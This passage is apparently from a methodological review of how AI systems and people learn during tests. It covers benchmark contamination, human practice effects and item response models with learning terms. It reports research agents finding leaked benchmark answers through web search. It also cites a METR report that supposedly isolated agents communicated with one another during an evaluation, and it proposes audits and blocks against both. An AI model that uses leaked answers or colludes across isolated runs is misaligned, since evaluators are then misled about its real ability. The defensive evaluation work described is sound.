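The closest more recent evidence comes from *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, a small general model, on 83 unlabeled questions from AMC, another mathematics competition, then tested it on those questions and on three other benchmarks. They also introduced CANON, a method in which a copy of the model that has seen a majority solution teaches one that has not. They chose their settings on separate questions to avoid tuning on the test. The table gives gains over the untrained model in percentage points.

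| Training method | Answer key | AMC (trained on) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote reinforcement learning | No | 4.3 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| CANON | No | 10.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 180 steps | Yes | 13.6 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

Majority-vote training helped about as much on AIME 2024 as on the questions the model had trained on, so memorized answers cannot explain the whole gain. But the table does not show how much of the AMC gain was item-specific, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and room for improvement. Repeating Dubey's comparison would require a second set of AMC questions that the model had not trained on.

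Other results on transfer are mixed. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that majority-vote training improved scores on almost every benchmark the model had not trained on. But *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the same kind of training lowered accuracy on logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. Gkountouras and colleagues found that CANON worsened performance on questions where the majority was confidently wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a system usually needs outside supervision to identify a bias in its majority answer.

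Access to the test questions can make a comparison unfair even when it doesn't inflate scores. *TestNUC* (2025) describes a method that uses similar unlabeled items when it answers. Its accuracy rose as the pool of unlabeled items grew, with little further gain after 8,000 to 10,000 items. A system that sees the whole test at once may therefore beat an equally capable one that sees each item alone.

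### Answers on the web

An agent that can search the web may find the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem on six medical benchmarks. In the mildest case, a search returned the address of a site likely to host benchmark material. In more serious cases, the agent opened a page containing the question, or the question together with its answer. The researchers matched addresses against known patterns, measured the longest passage that a page shared with the question, and had a language model judge whether the page gave the answer. When checked against human labels on one benchmark, the language model caught 83% of the answer leaks and raised no false alarms.

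The main agent studied was Tongyi DeepResearch, which is openly available. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it found the answer online for about 24% of the questions and got about 95% of those right. On MedXpertQA, which is harder, it correctly answered 17 of the 23 questions (74%) whose answers it found online, compared with 41% of all questions.

Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general benchmark. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where no search returned a suspicious address (20.8%). But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the questions, which can account for 2 points at most. The rest can be attributed to contamination only if the questions with and without suspicious addresses are equally hard,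 and they may not be. On two of the other benchmarks, the agent did worse on the questions with suspicious addresses.

The share of questions with leaked answers can also be much larger than the resulting increase in the score. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so search could have added only about 2 points in total.

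Restoring the agent's saved state does not help here, because the answers will still be online at the next run. The evaluator has to block access to them, and how to do that depends on the benchmark. Valyu, an agent that seems to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions are based on PubMed articles. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) suggests allowing access only to approved sites when the test runs on the evaluator's own servers. For tests on the live web, where looking things up is part of the ability being tested, it suggests putting dates on the tasks and their answers.

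Commercial agents often hide their searches, so an auditor may need a check that uses only right-or-wrong marks. *CleanScore* (2026) offers one for models whose training data may have contained the test. The auditor compares accuracy on the published wording of a question with accuracy on independently written versions that need the same answer and reasoning. A higher score on the published wording suggests that the model has encountered it before. The same comparison could reveal test questions stored in an agent's notes, but it could miss a web leak if the agent finds the original page by searching with the reworded question.

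### Files shared between runs

Answers can leak even when a closed network blocks the public web. Dong and colleagues point to answers in the index that an agent searches and to evaluation logs that developers later use for training. Runs that share a disk, a cache or a memory store can also pass solutions to one another through ordinary files, which remain after the model's context and weights are restored. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during an evaluation.

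An evaluator can check whether runs are connected by putting a random string in the files of one run and searching the others for it. The runs may still be connected some other way if the string doesn't turn up, so the evaluator should also list every file and service that each run can read or write.

### The audit checklist

The evaluator can close a route with a reset or a block, or leave it open and measure what the system learns through it. A reset suits information that the system stores during the test but would not retain in real use. A block suits information that no user would supply, such as the answer key. If the evaluator wants to include the learning in the estimate, they should leave the route open and compare the system with a frozen copy of itself.

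| Route | What enters | Check | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier items in the context | Question text, the system's own answers | Log the full input for a late item | **Reset:** open a new context for each item |
| Notes and stored answers | The same, plus any feedback | Compare the store before and after each item | **Measure** if the system will keep notes in use; otherwise **reset** |
| Adapter trained on a task's examples | Answers printed in the task | Compare weight checksums at the start of each task | **Reset:** discard the adapter after each task |
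| Training on question text | Question text | Compare weight checksums | **Measure:** also score on new questions of the same kind |
| Majority-vote training | Question text, the model's own majority answers | Compare weight checksums; look for repeated requests | **Measure:** also score on new questions of the same kind |
| Marks or answers shown after an item | Right-or-wrong feedback, correct answers | Read every message the system receives | **Block** unless users will give the same feedback |
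| Settings chosen by test score | Total scores | Keep a record of every scored run | **Block:** choose settings on separate questions |
| Web pages | Question text, correct answers | Log searches and the text of opened pages | **Block:** allow only approved sites or a cleaned copy of the web |
| Shared files, caches and logs | Anything another run has stored | Plant a random string and search for it | **Block:** give each run its own storage |

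## Practice effects in human testing

An audit finds ways a system could learn from a test but does not measure how much that learning would change its score. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for nearly a century, mostly by giving them a test twice. A *practice effect* (or retest effect) is a change in a person's score caused by having taken the same or a similar test before.

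### How much a second attempt adds

*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) pooled 50 studies of cognitive ability tests, with 107 samples and 134,436 people. When people retook a test, their scores rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, after adjustment for sampling and measurement error. That is about 4 points on an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15, and would move someone from the middle of the first-time scores to about the 60th percentile. Gains were larger when people had coaching between the tests and when both tests used identical questions.

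Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests*, cite the same 2007 analysis for a slightly lower gain of 0.24 from 75 samples. They don't explain the difference, but the analysis also included people who took a test more than twice, so the lower figure is most likely the gain from the first test to the second alone, perhaps before the adjustment. The two figures differ by only 0.3 IQ points.

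Score changes after the second attempt matter more for a system that may take a test many times. In *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018) pooled 786 test outcomes from 122 studies and 153,185 people, who took up to four tests. They found no further gain after the third test. The size of the effect depended on the kind of thinking the test required, the time between tests, the test-taker's age and whether the forms were identical.

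Other tests level off later or not at all. In the working-memory analysis, which covered tests of holding information in mind while using it, Scharfen and colleagues found a gain of 0.28 standard deviations from the first test to the second and further gains up to the fourth. They looked as far as the seventh test, but only 16 of the 95 samples took at least four tests, and only six, with 103 people in total, took seven. Many of the samples that took more than three tests came from training studies, so the people who took the later tests are not a random selection of those who took the first.

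Speed can also keep improving with retesting. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) covers 21,810 people and shows response times falling over four tests without reaching a plateau. This doesn't contradict the plateau in scores on other tests, because these were tests of mental speed. But an evaluator who records only accuracy could miss continuing improvement in speed.

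*Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026) reports much larger gains. Its 203 participants were tested three times and improved steadily, by about 10 IQ points, or two-thirds of a standard deviation, with each assessment. Memory improved most and creativity least. There was no fourth test, so the study cannot show whether gains level off after the third. The 10-point gain is more than twice the average in the 2007 analysis. One sample of 203 people should not replace the pooled estimate, but it is a good reason not to assume a 4-point gain on every test.

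An evaluator cannot assume that practice leaves a ranking intact, because some people may gain more from it than others. Pallentin and colleagues found that people did not differ significantly in how fast their overall scores rose, but they did differ in how fast they improved in processing speed and creativity. The children in Stevenson's dynamic tests also differed widely in how much they gained from training.

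### What the higher score means

When a test is used to select people, it matters most whether those who score higher the second time also do better afterward. *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005) found that people who repeated real admission tests scored half a standard deviation higher on a cognitive ability test and a third of a standard deviation higher on tests of knowledge and situational judgment. Part of the rise may be regression to the mean. People usually retake an admission test because they failed it, and some failed through bad luck, so their average would have risen even without practice.

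In the follow-up, people who had passed at the first attempt did better academically than people with the same test score who had passed at the second. A second-attempt score therefore overstated later academic performance, compared with the same score from a first attempt. On the knowledge test, however, the second score predicted later performance better than the first. A retest can measure some things better and others worse, and an evaluator cannot tell which has happened from the size of the gain alone.

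Practice can also hide a decline when researchers study aging by testing the same people repeatedly over many years. If aging lowers someone's score by 4 points and practice raises it by 4, the researcher sees no change. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008), in *Implications of short term retest effects for longitudinal change*, warn that researchers often ignore gains from practice because they assume these gains are small or short-lived, although they can average 0.40 standard deviations or more. Estimates of how long practice effects take to disappear range from about two to thirteen years, according to the working-memory analysis by Scharfen and colleagues.

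### Memory, strategy, familiarity and anxiety

Several things can raise a score on a second attempt. People may remember particular questions or work out a strategy for that type of question. They may also know the format and feel less anxious. The ability itself may have improved, though Scharfen and colleagues think a retest alone is unlikely to improve a complex ability. Salthouse (2013) separates such causes by how far they are likely to generalize. The table shows where each should produce a gain.

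| Cause | Same questions again | New questions of the same kind | A different test of the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of particular questions | Yes | No | No |
| Strategy for this kind of question | Yes | Yes | Only if the test is very similar |
| Familiarity with the format | Yes | Yes | Only if the format is the same |
| Less anxiety | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Real improvement in the ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

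Familiarity and lower anxiety can make the second score more accurate. If someone loses marks on a first attempt because the answer sheet is confusing, that score understates their ability. Remembering questions makes the second score less accurate, because it raises the score without any improvement in what the test is supposed to measure.

Psychologists separate memory of particular questions from the other causes with *alternate forms*, different sets of questions built to be equally difficult. One group takes the same form twice, and another takes a new form the second time. The gain on a new form is transferable, and any extra gain on the old form is item-specific. In both large analyses of cognitive ability tests, the form affected the gain, and Hausknecht and colleagues found larger gains with identical forms, as the memory explanation predicts. The effect of form was also tested in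 the working-memory analysis, but the factors listed there as changing the gain are the time between tests and the year of publication, not the form.

New questions do not remove all of the practice effect. In *Practice Effects with Traditional Mental Test Items*, Wing studied applicants to a US federal employment program who took one form of a test battery plus a randomly assigned extra part from an alternate form. Scores rose slightly but consistently from the first form to the second. An evaluator who writes new questions for every sitting will therefore remove only the gain that comes from seeing the same questions again.

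The format of the first test also affects the gain. In *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect*, Arendasy and Sommer (2017) randomly assigned 960 people to five combinations of test format and retest form, and gave them four cognitive tests twice, about a month apart. The gains were substantially smaller when the first test was adaptive, meaning that a computer chose each question to suit the test-taker. Arendasy and Sommer concluded that people learn while taking the first test and that the adaptive format prevents some of this learning. If they are right, much of the gain measured at the second test comes from learning during the first.

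### The experiment with Raven's matrices

Much of the argument about what causes practice effects concerns Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a widely used test of reasoning. Each question is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. The figures follow unstated rules, and the test-taker picks the missing one from eight options. The questions get harder as the test goes on, and nobody tells the test-taker which answers were right.

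In *Mechanisms and Implications of Retest Effects in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices*, Neaton (2023) tried to separate the effects of memory and strategy in an online experiment with 555 students. One group took the same 18-question form twice, about a week apart. Another group took two different forms, and a control group did an unrelated task in the first session. Each form had a ten-minute limit. Without feedback, remembering an earlier answer doesn't reveal whether it was right, so Neaton expected memory to help mainly by saving time for other questions.

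Scores rose in the second session, and the gain did not differ significantly between identical and alternate forms. Neaton attributes the gain to strategy learning, because memory of particular questions could not have helped the group that got new ones. The data do not support so strong a conclusion. Which session a score came from explained only 0.3% of the variation in scores, and an experiment can easily miss an extra gain from memory when the whole gain is that small. The larger analyses do find an effect of test form. Neaton also did not observe students' strategies, so students given the new form may have improved just because they were used to the test.

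One of the two forms was easier, and this difference in difficulty explained about 1% of the variation, more than three times as much as practice did. If every student had taken the easier form second, the difference between forms would have looked like a large practice effect. Neaton avoided this by varying the order of the forms.

Repeating Raven's once did not appear to make it a worse measure of reasoning, though there is no firm evidence that it made it a better one. Scores from the second session correlated more strongly with two other reasoning tests (0.56) than scores from the first session did (0.47). But students took those other tests in the second session, and people's performance may be more consistent within a day than across a week. The control group, which took Raven's only once and on the same day as the other tests, had a correlation of 0.50, which was not significantly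 different from either figure.

### Do people learn the rules during the test?

If people learn a strategy from Raven's matrices, they might start to benefit during the first sitting. A grid may combine several rules, and many rules return in later grids, so people have many chances to practice them. Several studies have reported such learning, but much of the evidence comes from experiments that made learning easier than in the standard test, for example by giving feedback or showing more questions.

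Lozano and Revuelta (2020), in *Investigating operation-specific learning effects in the Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices*, looked for rule learning in the answers of 293 people who took the test under standard conditions. Their statistical model allowed each rule to get easier or harder every time it appeared. They found no evidence that people learned the rules. Every rule seemed to get harder with practice, which Lozano and Revuelta interpreted as fatigue. People did seem to get used to some of the figures' visual features.

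Raven's was not built from a fixed list of rules, so its later questions might be harder for reasons the model doesn't include. That extra difficulty could look like fatigue or hide real learning. *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices* (Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta, 2025) therefore used the answers of 765 military recruits to 34 questions from a test that Embretson had generated from explicit rules.

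This time one rule got easier for everyone, the one in which a feature such as the number of dots grows or shrinks by steps along a row. A rule in which two figures combine to make a third got harder on average and easier for only 19% of the recruits. Those who improved more on this rule also tended to do better on a separate battery of ability tests. Figures with distorted shapes got easier for 37% of recruits. Two other rules got harder, and one showed no clear change.

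The 2025 study supports rule learning for only part of the test and, with one rule, for only some of the people. Even this finding depends on the model, and none of the versions that Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta tried fitted the data well. The model assumes that difficulty changes by the same amount with each use of a rule, and that the difficulty of a question is the sum of the difficulties of its parts. If two rules are harder together than that sum suggests, and questions that combine them come late in the test, the rules will seem to get harder with practice.

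von Gugelberg and Troche (2025), in *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures*, tracked the eye movements of 210 people taking Raven's. Some people study the grid and work out the missing figure before they look at the options. Others go back and forth, ruling out options one at a time. People who work out the figure first tend to score higher, so a shift toward that approach during the test could be a form of learning.

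In research on Raven's, *item-position effect* means that people's results differ more and more as the test goes on, for reasons other than reasoning ability. The average need not rise or fall. Earlier studies found the effect even when the questions came in a nearly random order, so increasing difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. Von Gugelberg and Troche found that changes of strategy were related to this effect and not to reasoning ability, but their measures gave conflicting evidence about the direction of the change. People switched between the grid and the options less often toward the end, which suggests that more of them were working out the figure first. Yet they also looked at the options sooner, which suggests the reverse. The share of time they spent on the grid had no clear trend. People's strategies do seem to change during the test, but these data don't show that the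 strategies improve.

### Fatigue and effort

On long school tests, students usually answer a question correctly less often when it comes near the end, and researchers commonly attribute this to falling effort. Falling effort may also explain why some rules in the matrices studies became harder as the test went on. Any change in performance across a test is the sum of such losses and whatever the test-taker learns, so steady performance does not prove that nothing was learned. The test-taker may have gained 5 points from practice and lost 5 to fatigue.

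Another difficulty is that the questions at the end usually differ from those at the start. Naberman, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Platform-Embedded Measurement of Online Learning*, solved this by swapping the first and last questions for a random half of students on StudyGo, a Dutch practice site for secondary schools. They analyzed 53,035 answers from 6,337 students, on sets that averaged seven questions.

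| Question | Wrong when it came first | Wrong when it came last |
|---|---|---|
| Normally first | 35% | 32% |
| Normally last | 24% | 21% |

Students answered the same question correctly about 3 points more often at the end of a set than at the start. The swap was necessary to separate this gain from differences in difficulty. In the table, errors in the normal order fell 14 points, from 35% on the first question to 21% on the last, but about 11 of those points were due to the last question being easier.

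The 3-point gain is probably not typical of all practice sets. Naberman and colleagues kept only sets in which errors already fell from one question to the next, because they wanted sets that stayed on one topic. This favors sets where students learn. Naberman and colleagues don't say whether they used the same answers for both the selection and the analysis. If they did, the selection could also favor sets where students did badly on the first question and well on the last by chance. The outcome was immediate accuracy, so the gain may be partly due to warming up, and nobody checked whether it lasted. One of the researchers works for the company that makes StudyGo.

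This result is compatible with the decline on long tests. Students answering seven questions on one topic can learn from the earlier ones and have little time to get tired, while on a long test covering many topics they learn less that helps with later questions and have more time to tire. An evaluator cannot predict whether performance will rise or fall during a test without considering the test's length and how similar its questions are.

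### What carries over to AI systems

The experimental designs from this research carry over best to AI systems. Comparing old questions with new ones separates item-specific gains from transferable ones for any kind of test-taker, and varying the question order keeps differences between questions from being mistaken for learning. Some of the causes of practice effects also carry over. GPT-4o's program for the Game of 24 is a strategy learned without feedback, and a model trained on multiple-choice questions has an advantage much like a student's familiarity with the format. There is no comparable reason to expect lower anxiety to raise a model's score.

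The sizes of human practice effects do not apply to AI systems. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations is relative to the spread of scores among people, and the spread among AI systems depends on which ones the evaluator chooses to test. If their scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 0.26 standard deviations is about 5 points, but it is only about 1 point for closely matched models with a standard deviation of 4 points. Subtracting a human practice effect from an AI system's score would therefore be arbitrary.

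Memory differs even more between people and AI agents. People forget questions over months and years, and longer gaps between tests generally reduce their gains. An agent that saves a question to a file can have the exact wording a year later, so waiting between tests does not prevent gains. But Neaton's point about feedback still applies, because an agent that stores its own wrong answer may repeat it, so storing answers guarantees a higher score only if they are right. Stored answers can also save time or computation for other questions, as Neaton expected of memory in a timed test, so evaluators should record how much of each the system uses.

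There is also no reason to expect an AI system's scores to plateau after the third attempt. Scharfen and colleagues suggest that people level off because they find most of the useful strategies and lose most of their anxiety in the first few tests. A system that adds to its notes or updates its weights has no such stopping point. It might improve all at once after several attempts with no gain, so three flat results in a row would not show that it had stopped learning.

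Software does not get tired, but its later answers can still be worse. A model may lose accuracy as its context grows, and an agent may have little time or computation left for the last questions if the whole test shares one budget. On a graph of scores by position, either problem could look like human fatigue. Giving the model a new context or a separate budget for each question would show whether context length or the shared budget was the cause.

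Neaton had to compare separate groups of students who were similar only on average. An evaluator who can reset an AI system can give one copy the old questions, another new ones and a third no practice, all from the same starting state. Commercial systems do not always allow this. An evaluator who cannot save or restore the system's memory is in much the same position as a psychologist, and needs random assignment and many separate runs.

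## Estimating learning from the order of answers

An evaluator who cannot save or restore a system's state may have only a list of its answers, in the order it gave them. If the system learned during the test, it should have done better on later items than their difficulty alone would predict. Psychometricians look for this improvement by adding a learning term to the Rasch model. Their models differ in what they count as experience, which determines whether they can detect any learning from a single fixed order of items.

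### Three versions of the learning term

In log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of success), the Rasch model is just θ − b. The simplest learning model adds a fixed amount for every item the test-taker has already met:

log odds of a correct answer = θ + λ(k − 1) − b

Here k is the item's position in the test and λ (lambda) is the gain per item. For the learner that improved from 40% to 64% over 100 items, λ was 0.01.

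Verhelst and Glas (1991), in *A Dynamic Generalization Of The Rasch Model*, count correct answers instead:

log odds of a correct answer = θ + δr − b

Each of the r earlier correct answers adds δ (delta) to ability. Another version also adds ε (epsilon) for each of the w earlier wrong answers. If δ and ε are equal, the test taker learns the same amount from right and wrong answers, and the model reduces to the first one. All these versions assume that nothing is forgotten, so a success 90 items ago helps as much as one on the previous item. Verhelst and Glas call this assumption somewhat unrealistic, and it would be wrong for an agent that deletes old notes or loses early items from its context window.

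The third kind of model tracks practice on particular *operations*, the separate steps or rules that an item requires. Scheiblechner proposed it in 1972, and Fischer and Formann developed it in 1982:

log odds of a correct answer = θ − Σ w(α − δn)

The sum runs over the operations. For each one, w is the number of times the current item uses it, α (alpha) is its difficulty at the start of the test, n is the number of times earlier items used it, and δ (delta) is the fall in difficulty with each use. An operation that starts at a difficulty of 1.0 and gets 0.05 easier with each use has a difficulty of 0.7 after six uses. In this model, practice on one operation does not make the others easier. *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning* (Lozano and Revuelta, 2021) extended the model so that the effect of practice can depend on whether the test-taker answered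 the item correctly.

### What a fixed order hides

Suppose the learner with λ = 0.01 takes a test in which each item is 0.01 harder than the one before. Ability and difficulty rise together, so θ − b stays at −0.405 and the chance of success stays at 40% throughout. The learner's answers don't show that it has gained a full unit of ability, because a frozen system with a 40% chance of success on each of 100 equally difficult items would produce the same pattern.

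Verhelst and Glas point out that an analyst can add any constant c to the gain per item, add c(k − 1) to the difficulty of the item in position k, and get exactly the same predictions. Testing a million copies in this order would therefore give a very precise estimate of the 40% but no information about λ. Statisticians say such a parameter is not *identified*.

A good fit to the ordinary Rasch model is therefore no evidence against learning. Lozano and Revuelta simulated 100 sets of answers from people who learned from every use of an operation, whether or not they got the item right. Their checks of fit rejected the model in at most 3% of these sets, because the estimated item difficulties included the effect of learning. When the simulated people learned only from correct answers, the same checks rejected the model every time.

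The evaluator can recover the hidden gain by giving copies of the system the same items in different random orders, starting each copy from the same saved state. The table shows the chances of success on the easiest and hardest of the 100 items.

| Item | When it comes first | When it comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 40% | 64% |
| Hardest | 20% | 40% |

Each item can now be compared with itself at different positions. Averaged over all the items, the chance of success rises from about 29% in the first position to about 52% in the last, and the fitted model recovers λ = 0.01. Verhelst and Glas show that two orders are enough, without full randomization, if the two groups taking them are equivalent and at least one item changes position.

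Some school exams already provide data on how a question's position affects the success rate, because students get booklets with the questions in different orders. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023) uses a science question that was number 46 in one booklet and number 87 in another. The study estimates how much each step in position changes the success rate and adjusts the question's difficulty accordingly. Estimates for single questions can be noisy, so one of its methods pulls the least precise ones toward an average. *Multilevel Modeling of Item Position Effects* includes data from a reading test taken by more than 90,000 students, with trial questions in random positions. An AI evaluator who has to keep most of a test in a fixed order could likewise add a few extra questions in random positions.

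Learning is also harder to detect in an adaptive test. Because the test chooses harder items as the estimate of ability rises, the success rate stays near 50% even if the system is learning quickly. The evaluator then needs item difficulties measured on frozen systems, and has to assume that they also apply to the system being tested. Lozano and Revuelta suggest that a test could use previously measured practice effects to calculate, as it goes along, how difficult an item will be for a particular person at that point.

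### Counting correct answers

The version that counts correct answers can be fitted even when everyone takes the items in the same order. By item 50, every test-taker has seen the same 49 items, but one may have got 35 right and another 15. Item 50 has the same difficulty and position for both, so neither can explain a difference in their chances of getting it right. If δ is positive, the first test-taker should do better. However, that test-taker probably started with higher ability and would have done better anyway, so fitting the model requires separating the effect of starting ability from the effect of earlier correct answers.

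Estimating learning from the order of answers can be impossible without further assumptions. Suppose a large group of test-takers answers equally difficult items. Each person has a fixed chance of success, and these chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Among those who got r of the first n items right, the share who get the next one right is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is 75% for those with 8 right out of 10 and 25% for those with 2 right out of 10. Now suppose every member of a second group starts with a 50% chance, which changes to (r + 1)/(n + 2) as the test goes on. Each possible sequence of answers would be as common in one group as in the other, on a test of any length, so the answers cannot show which group's chances are changing.

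Verhelst and Glas use assumptions to separate the two explanations. In the simplest form of their model, each success adds the same amount to the log odds, which rules out the second group's pattern of change. They also assume that starting abilities are normally distributed and estimate their spread from the data. If the true distribution has a different shape, differences between people can appear as learning in the estimates, or the reverse.

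A common way to fit the ordinary Rasch model compares only people with the same total score, which avoids assumptions about how ability is spread. This doesn't work when the model includes a count of earlier successes, because the analyst must also hold constant each person's count before every item. Together with the total score, those counts determine every answer, so no variation remains from which to estimate δ. For example, on a three-item test, someone who got two right, with one success before item 2 and one before item 3, must have answered right, wrong, right.

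Assuming that abilities are normally distributed is plausible for thousands of schoolchildren but less so for a few dozen language models, many from the same families. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites simulations of how small samples of models and non-normal abilities affect item response estimates, and treats them as a reason to check whether a method can recover known item parameters under those conditions.

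Copies of one snapshot avoid the problem because they all start with the same ability, so there is no spread to estimate. If copies with 35 earlier successes do better on item 50 than copies with 15, something that happened during the test made the difference. It may not have been the successes themselves, since a copy that happened to write a useful note at item 3 would do better on items 4 to 49 as well as on item 50.

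Verguts and De Boeck (2000), in *A Rasch model for detecting learning while solving an intelligence test*, developed a Bayesian version of this approach and fitted it to a computer-administered intelligence test. They found that people learned during the test and that some might have learned faster than others. The model fitted the data satisfactorily, but the example of the two groups shows that a good fit alone cannot establish that learning was the cause. The original model cannot represent differences in learning speed because it gives everyone the same δ. Verhelst and Glas warn that separate learning rates for individuals are easy to write into the formula but hard to estimate.

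### Practice on particular operations

Operation-specific models can detect learning from mere practice when items come in a fixed order, because they treat each item's difficulty as the sum of the difficulties of its operations instead of estimating it separately. Differences in item difficulty therefore cannot simply account for a steady trend across the test. The operations must also recur in a varied enough pattern to separate their initial difficulty from the effect of practice. In the Bayesian version, a test needs at least twice as many items as operations.

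Lozano and Revuelta fitted their extended model to the answers of 536 people on 15 fraction-subtraction problems, which involved five arithmetic operations. The table shows the initial difficulty of each operation and how much it changed with each use. A minus sign in the last two columns means the operation got easier.

| Operation | Initial difficulty | Change after a correct item | Change after a wrong item |
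|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.56 | −0.68 | No clear change |
| 2 | 3.53 | −0.72 | −0.68 |
| 3 | −2.01 | +0.85 | +0.55 |
| 4 | −0.44 | No clear change | +0.49 |
| 5 | 1.07 | −0.33 | +0.70 |

Operation 2 was the hardest at first and got easier after both correct and wrong answers. In a model with the same operations but no learning term, operation 4 was the hardest and operation 2 was in the middle. In simulations with learning as strong as in the table, leaving out the learning term caused average errors of 1.1 to 1.7 units in the estimated difficulties. Lozano and Revuelta interpret the positive changes in difficulty as fatigue or loss of attention.

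Part of this result may reflect lasting differences between people rather than learning. Operation 5 apparently got easier for people who answered correctly and harder for people who did not, but the data would look the same if some people had always been better at operation 5. The model cannot represent such a difference because it gives each person only one overall ability. It also fixes the standard deviation of ability at 1. If these people varied more than that, the same people would keep succeeding more often than the model predicts, and the excess could be mistaken for learning from correct answers. The extended model fit much better than the alternatives, but none of those alternatives let people differ in particular skills.

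For AI systems, someone would also have to list the operations each item requires. This is feasible for fraction problems or puzzles that a program generates from explicit rules, but much harder for a software task that an agent could complete in several ways. As with Raven's matrices, any source of difficulty missing from the list can look like learning or fatigue.

### When the position effect is not a straight line

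All of these models assume that each unit of practice has the same effect throughout the test. *A Bayesian item response model for examining item position effects* (Trendtel and Robitzsch, 2021) found that this linear assumption does not hold in general in reading data from PISA 2000, an international survey of 15-year-olds. AI systems could depart from it even more sharply. GPT-4o's notes on the Game of 24 became far more useful once they contained a working program, so its gain would be closer to a sudden jump than a steady rise.

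Kanopka and Domingue (2025), in *A Position-Sensitive Mixture Item Response Model*, give each item two curves relating ability to the chance of success, one for when it appears early and one for when it appears late:

P(correct) = (1 − w) × P(early) + w × P(late)

The weight w depends on the item's position and on the test-taker. One person's answers may start to follow the late curve after 20 items and another's after 60. The model separates the person's contribution to the position effect from the item's.

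*A Unified Framework for Jointly modelling Response Times and Item Position Effects* (Bacci, Fabbricatore and Iannario, 2026) reviews simpler options. An analyst can estimate a separate effect for each position, let the effect differ between items, or add a second trait for each person, *persistence*, which is how well their performance holds up during the test. Position can also affect an item's *discrimination*, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The Rasch model assumes that all items discriminate equally. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which treats safe responses as correct answers, rejects this assumption on all eight benchmarks it examines. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, so the same gain in ability could change the log odds of success about ten times as much on one item as on another.

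A simple first step is to run many copies of the AI system, each with the questions in a random order, and plot the success rate for each block of ten positions. This requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it shows only the total effect of position, which includes both any learning and any harm from a longer context.

Changing the order can also change what the system learns. *LifeMem* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, compared results on the same tasks when similar ones were grouped together and when the order was random. An agent using GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1 with grouped tasks and 39.6 with random order. With a DeepSeek model, the scores were 48.0 and 44.3. Testing in random order would therefore underestimate how well these agents do for a user whose tasks arrive in groups. The evaluator can instead keep each group together and shuffle the order of the groups and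 of the tasks within them.

Some sequences cannot be shuffled without changing the test. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turns ordinary benchmarks into sequences in which earlier tasks provide information or strategies for later ones. If the evaluator moves a task ahead of the ones that prepare for it, the agent attempts it without the experience the sequence was meant to provide.

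Running a version without memory through the same orders shows how much of the variation does not come from learning. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) did this with three orders on six benchmarks, and accuracy without memory varied by at most 1.6 percentage points. Order affected the version with memory most on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and on a set of planning problems.

### Change within and between sessions

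A system may also change between test sessions. Truong and colleagues divide all change in ability into *within-session learning* (L) and *between-session drift* (S). L includes the effects of practice, feedback and fatigue. For people, S includes private study and forgetting. For an AI system, it might include a model update, a background process that reorganizes its notes, or experience with other users.

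Suppose an evaluator measures a system's ability at the start of two sessions, one day apart, and finds a rise of 0.3. The first session had 20 items, so the whole rise could come from learning at 0.015 per item, from drift of 0.3 in a day, or from some combination of the two. Truong and colleagues describe three ways to help distinguish learning from drift.

One way to separate learning from drift is to vary the length of the sessions or the gaps between them. Suppose the gap is one day, and ability rises by 0.3 when the first session has 20 items and by 0.5 when it has 40. The 20 extra items account for the extra 0.2, or 0.01 per item, which leaves 0.1 for the day's drift. This calculation assumes that the gain per item is constant and that drift does not depend on what the system did in the session. A background process that reorganizes notes could easily violate the second assumption,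 because a longer session gives it more notes to work on.

Another method is to insert *probes*, items without feedback, into a session that otherwise provides it. Probes are meant to measure ability at moments when feedback is not changing it. But people and AI systems can both learn without feedback, so they may learn from the probes themselves. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger kind of probe for systems that learn through stored notes. It scores the same held-out items at successive stages of the system's memory, never lets those items update the memory, and fits a line to the scores. Because the items stay the same, a rising line cannot come from easier items.

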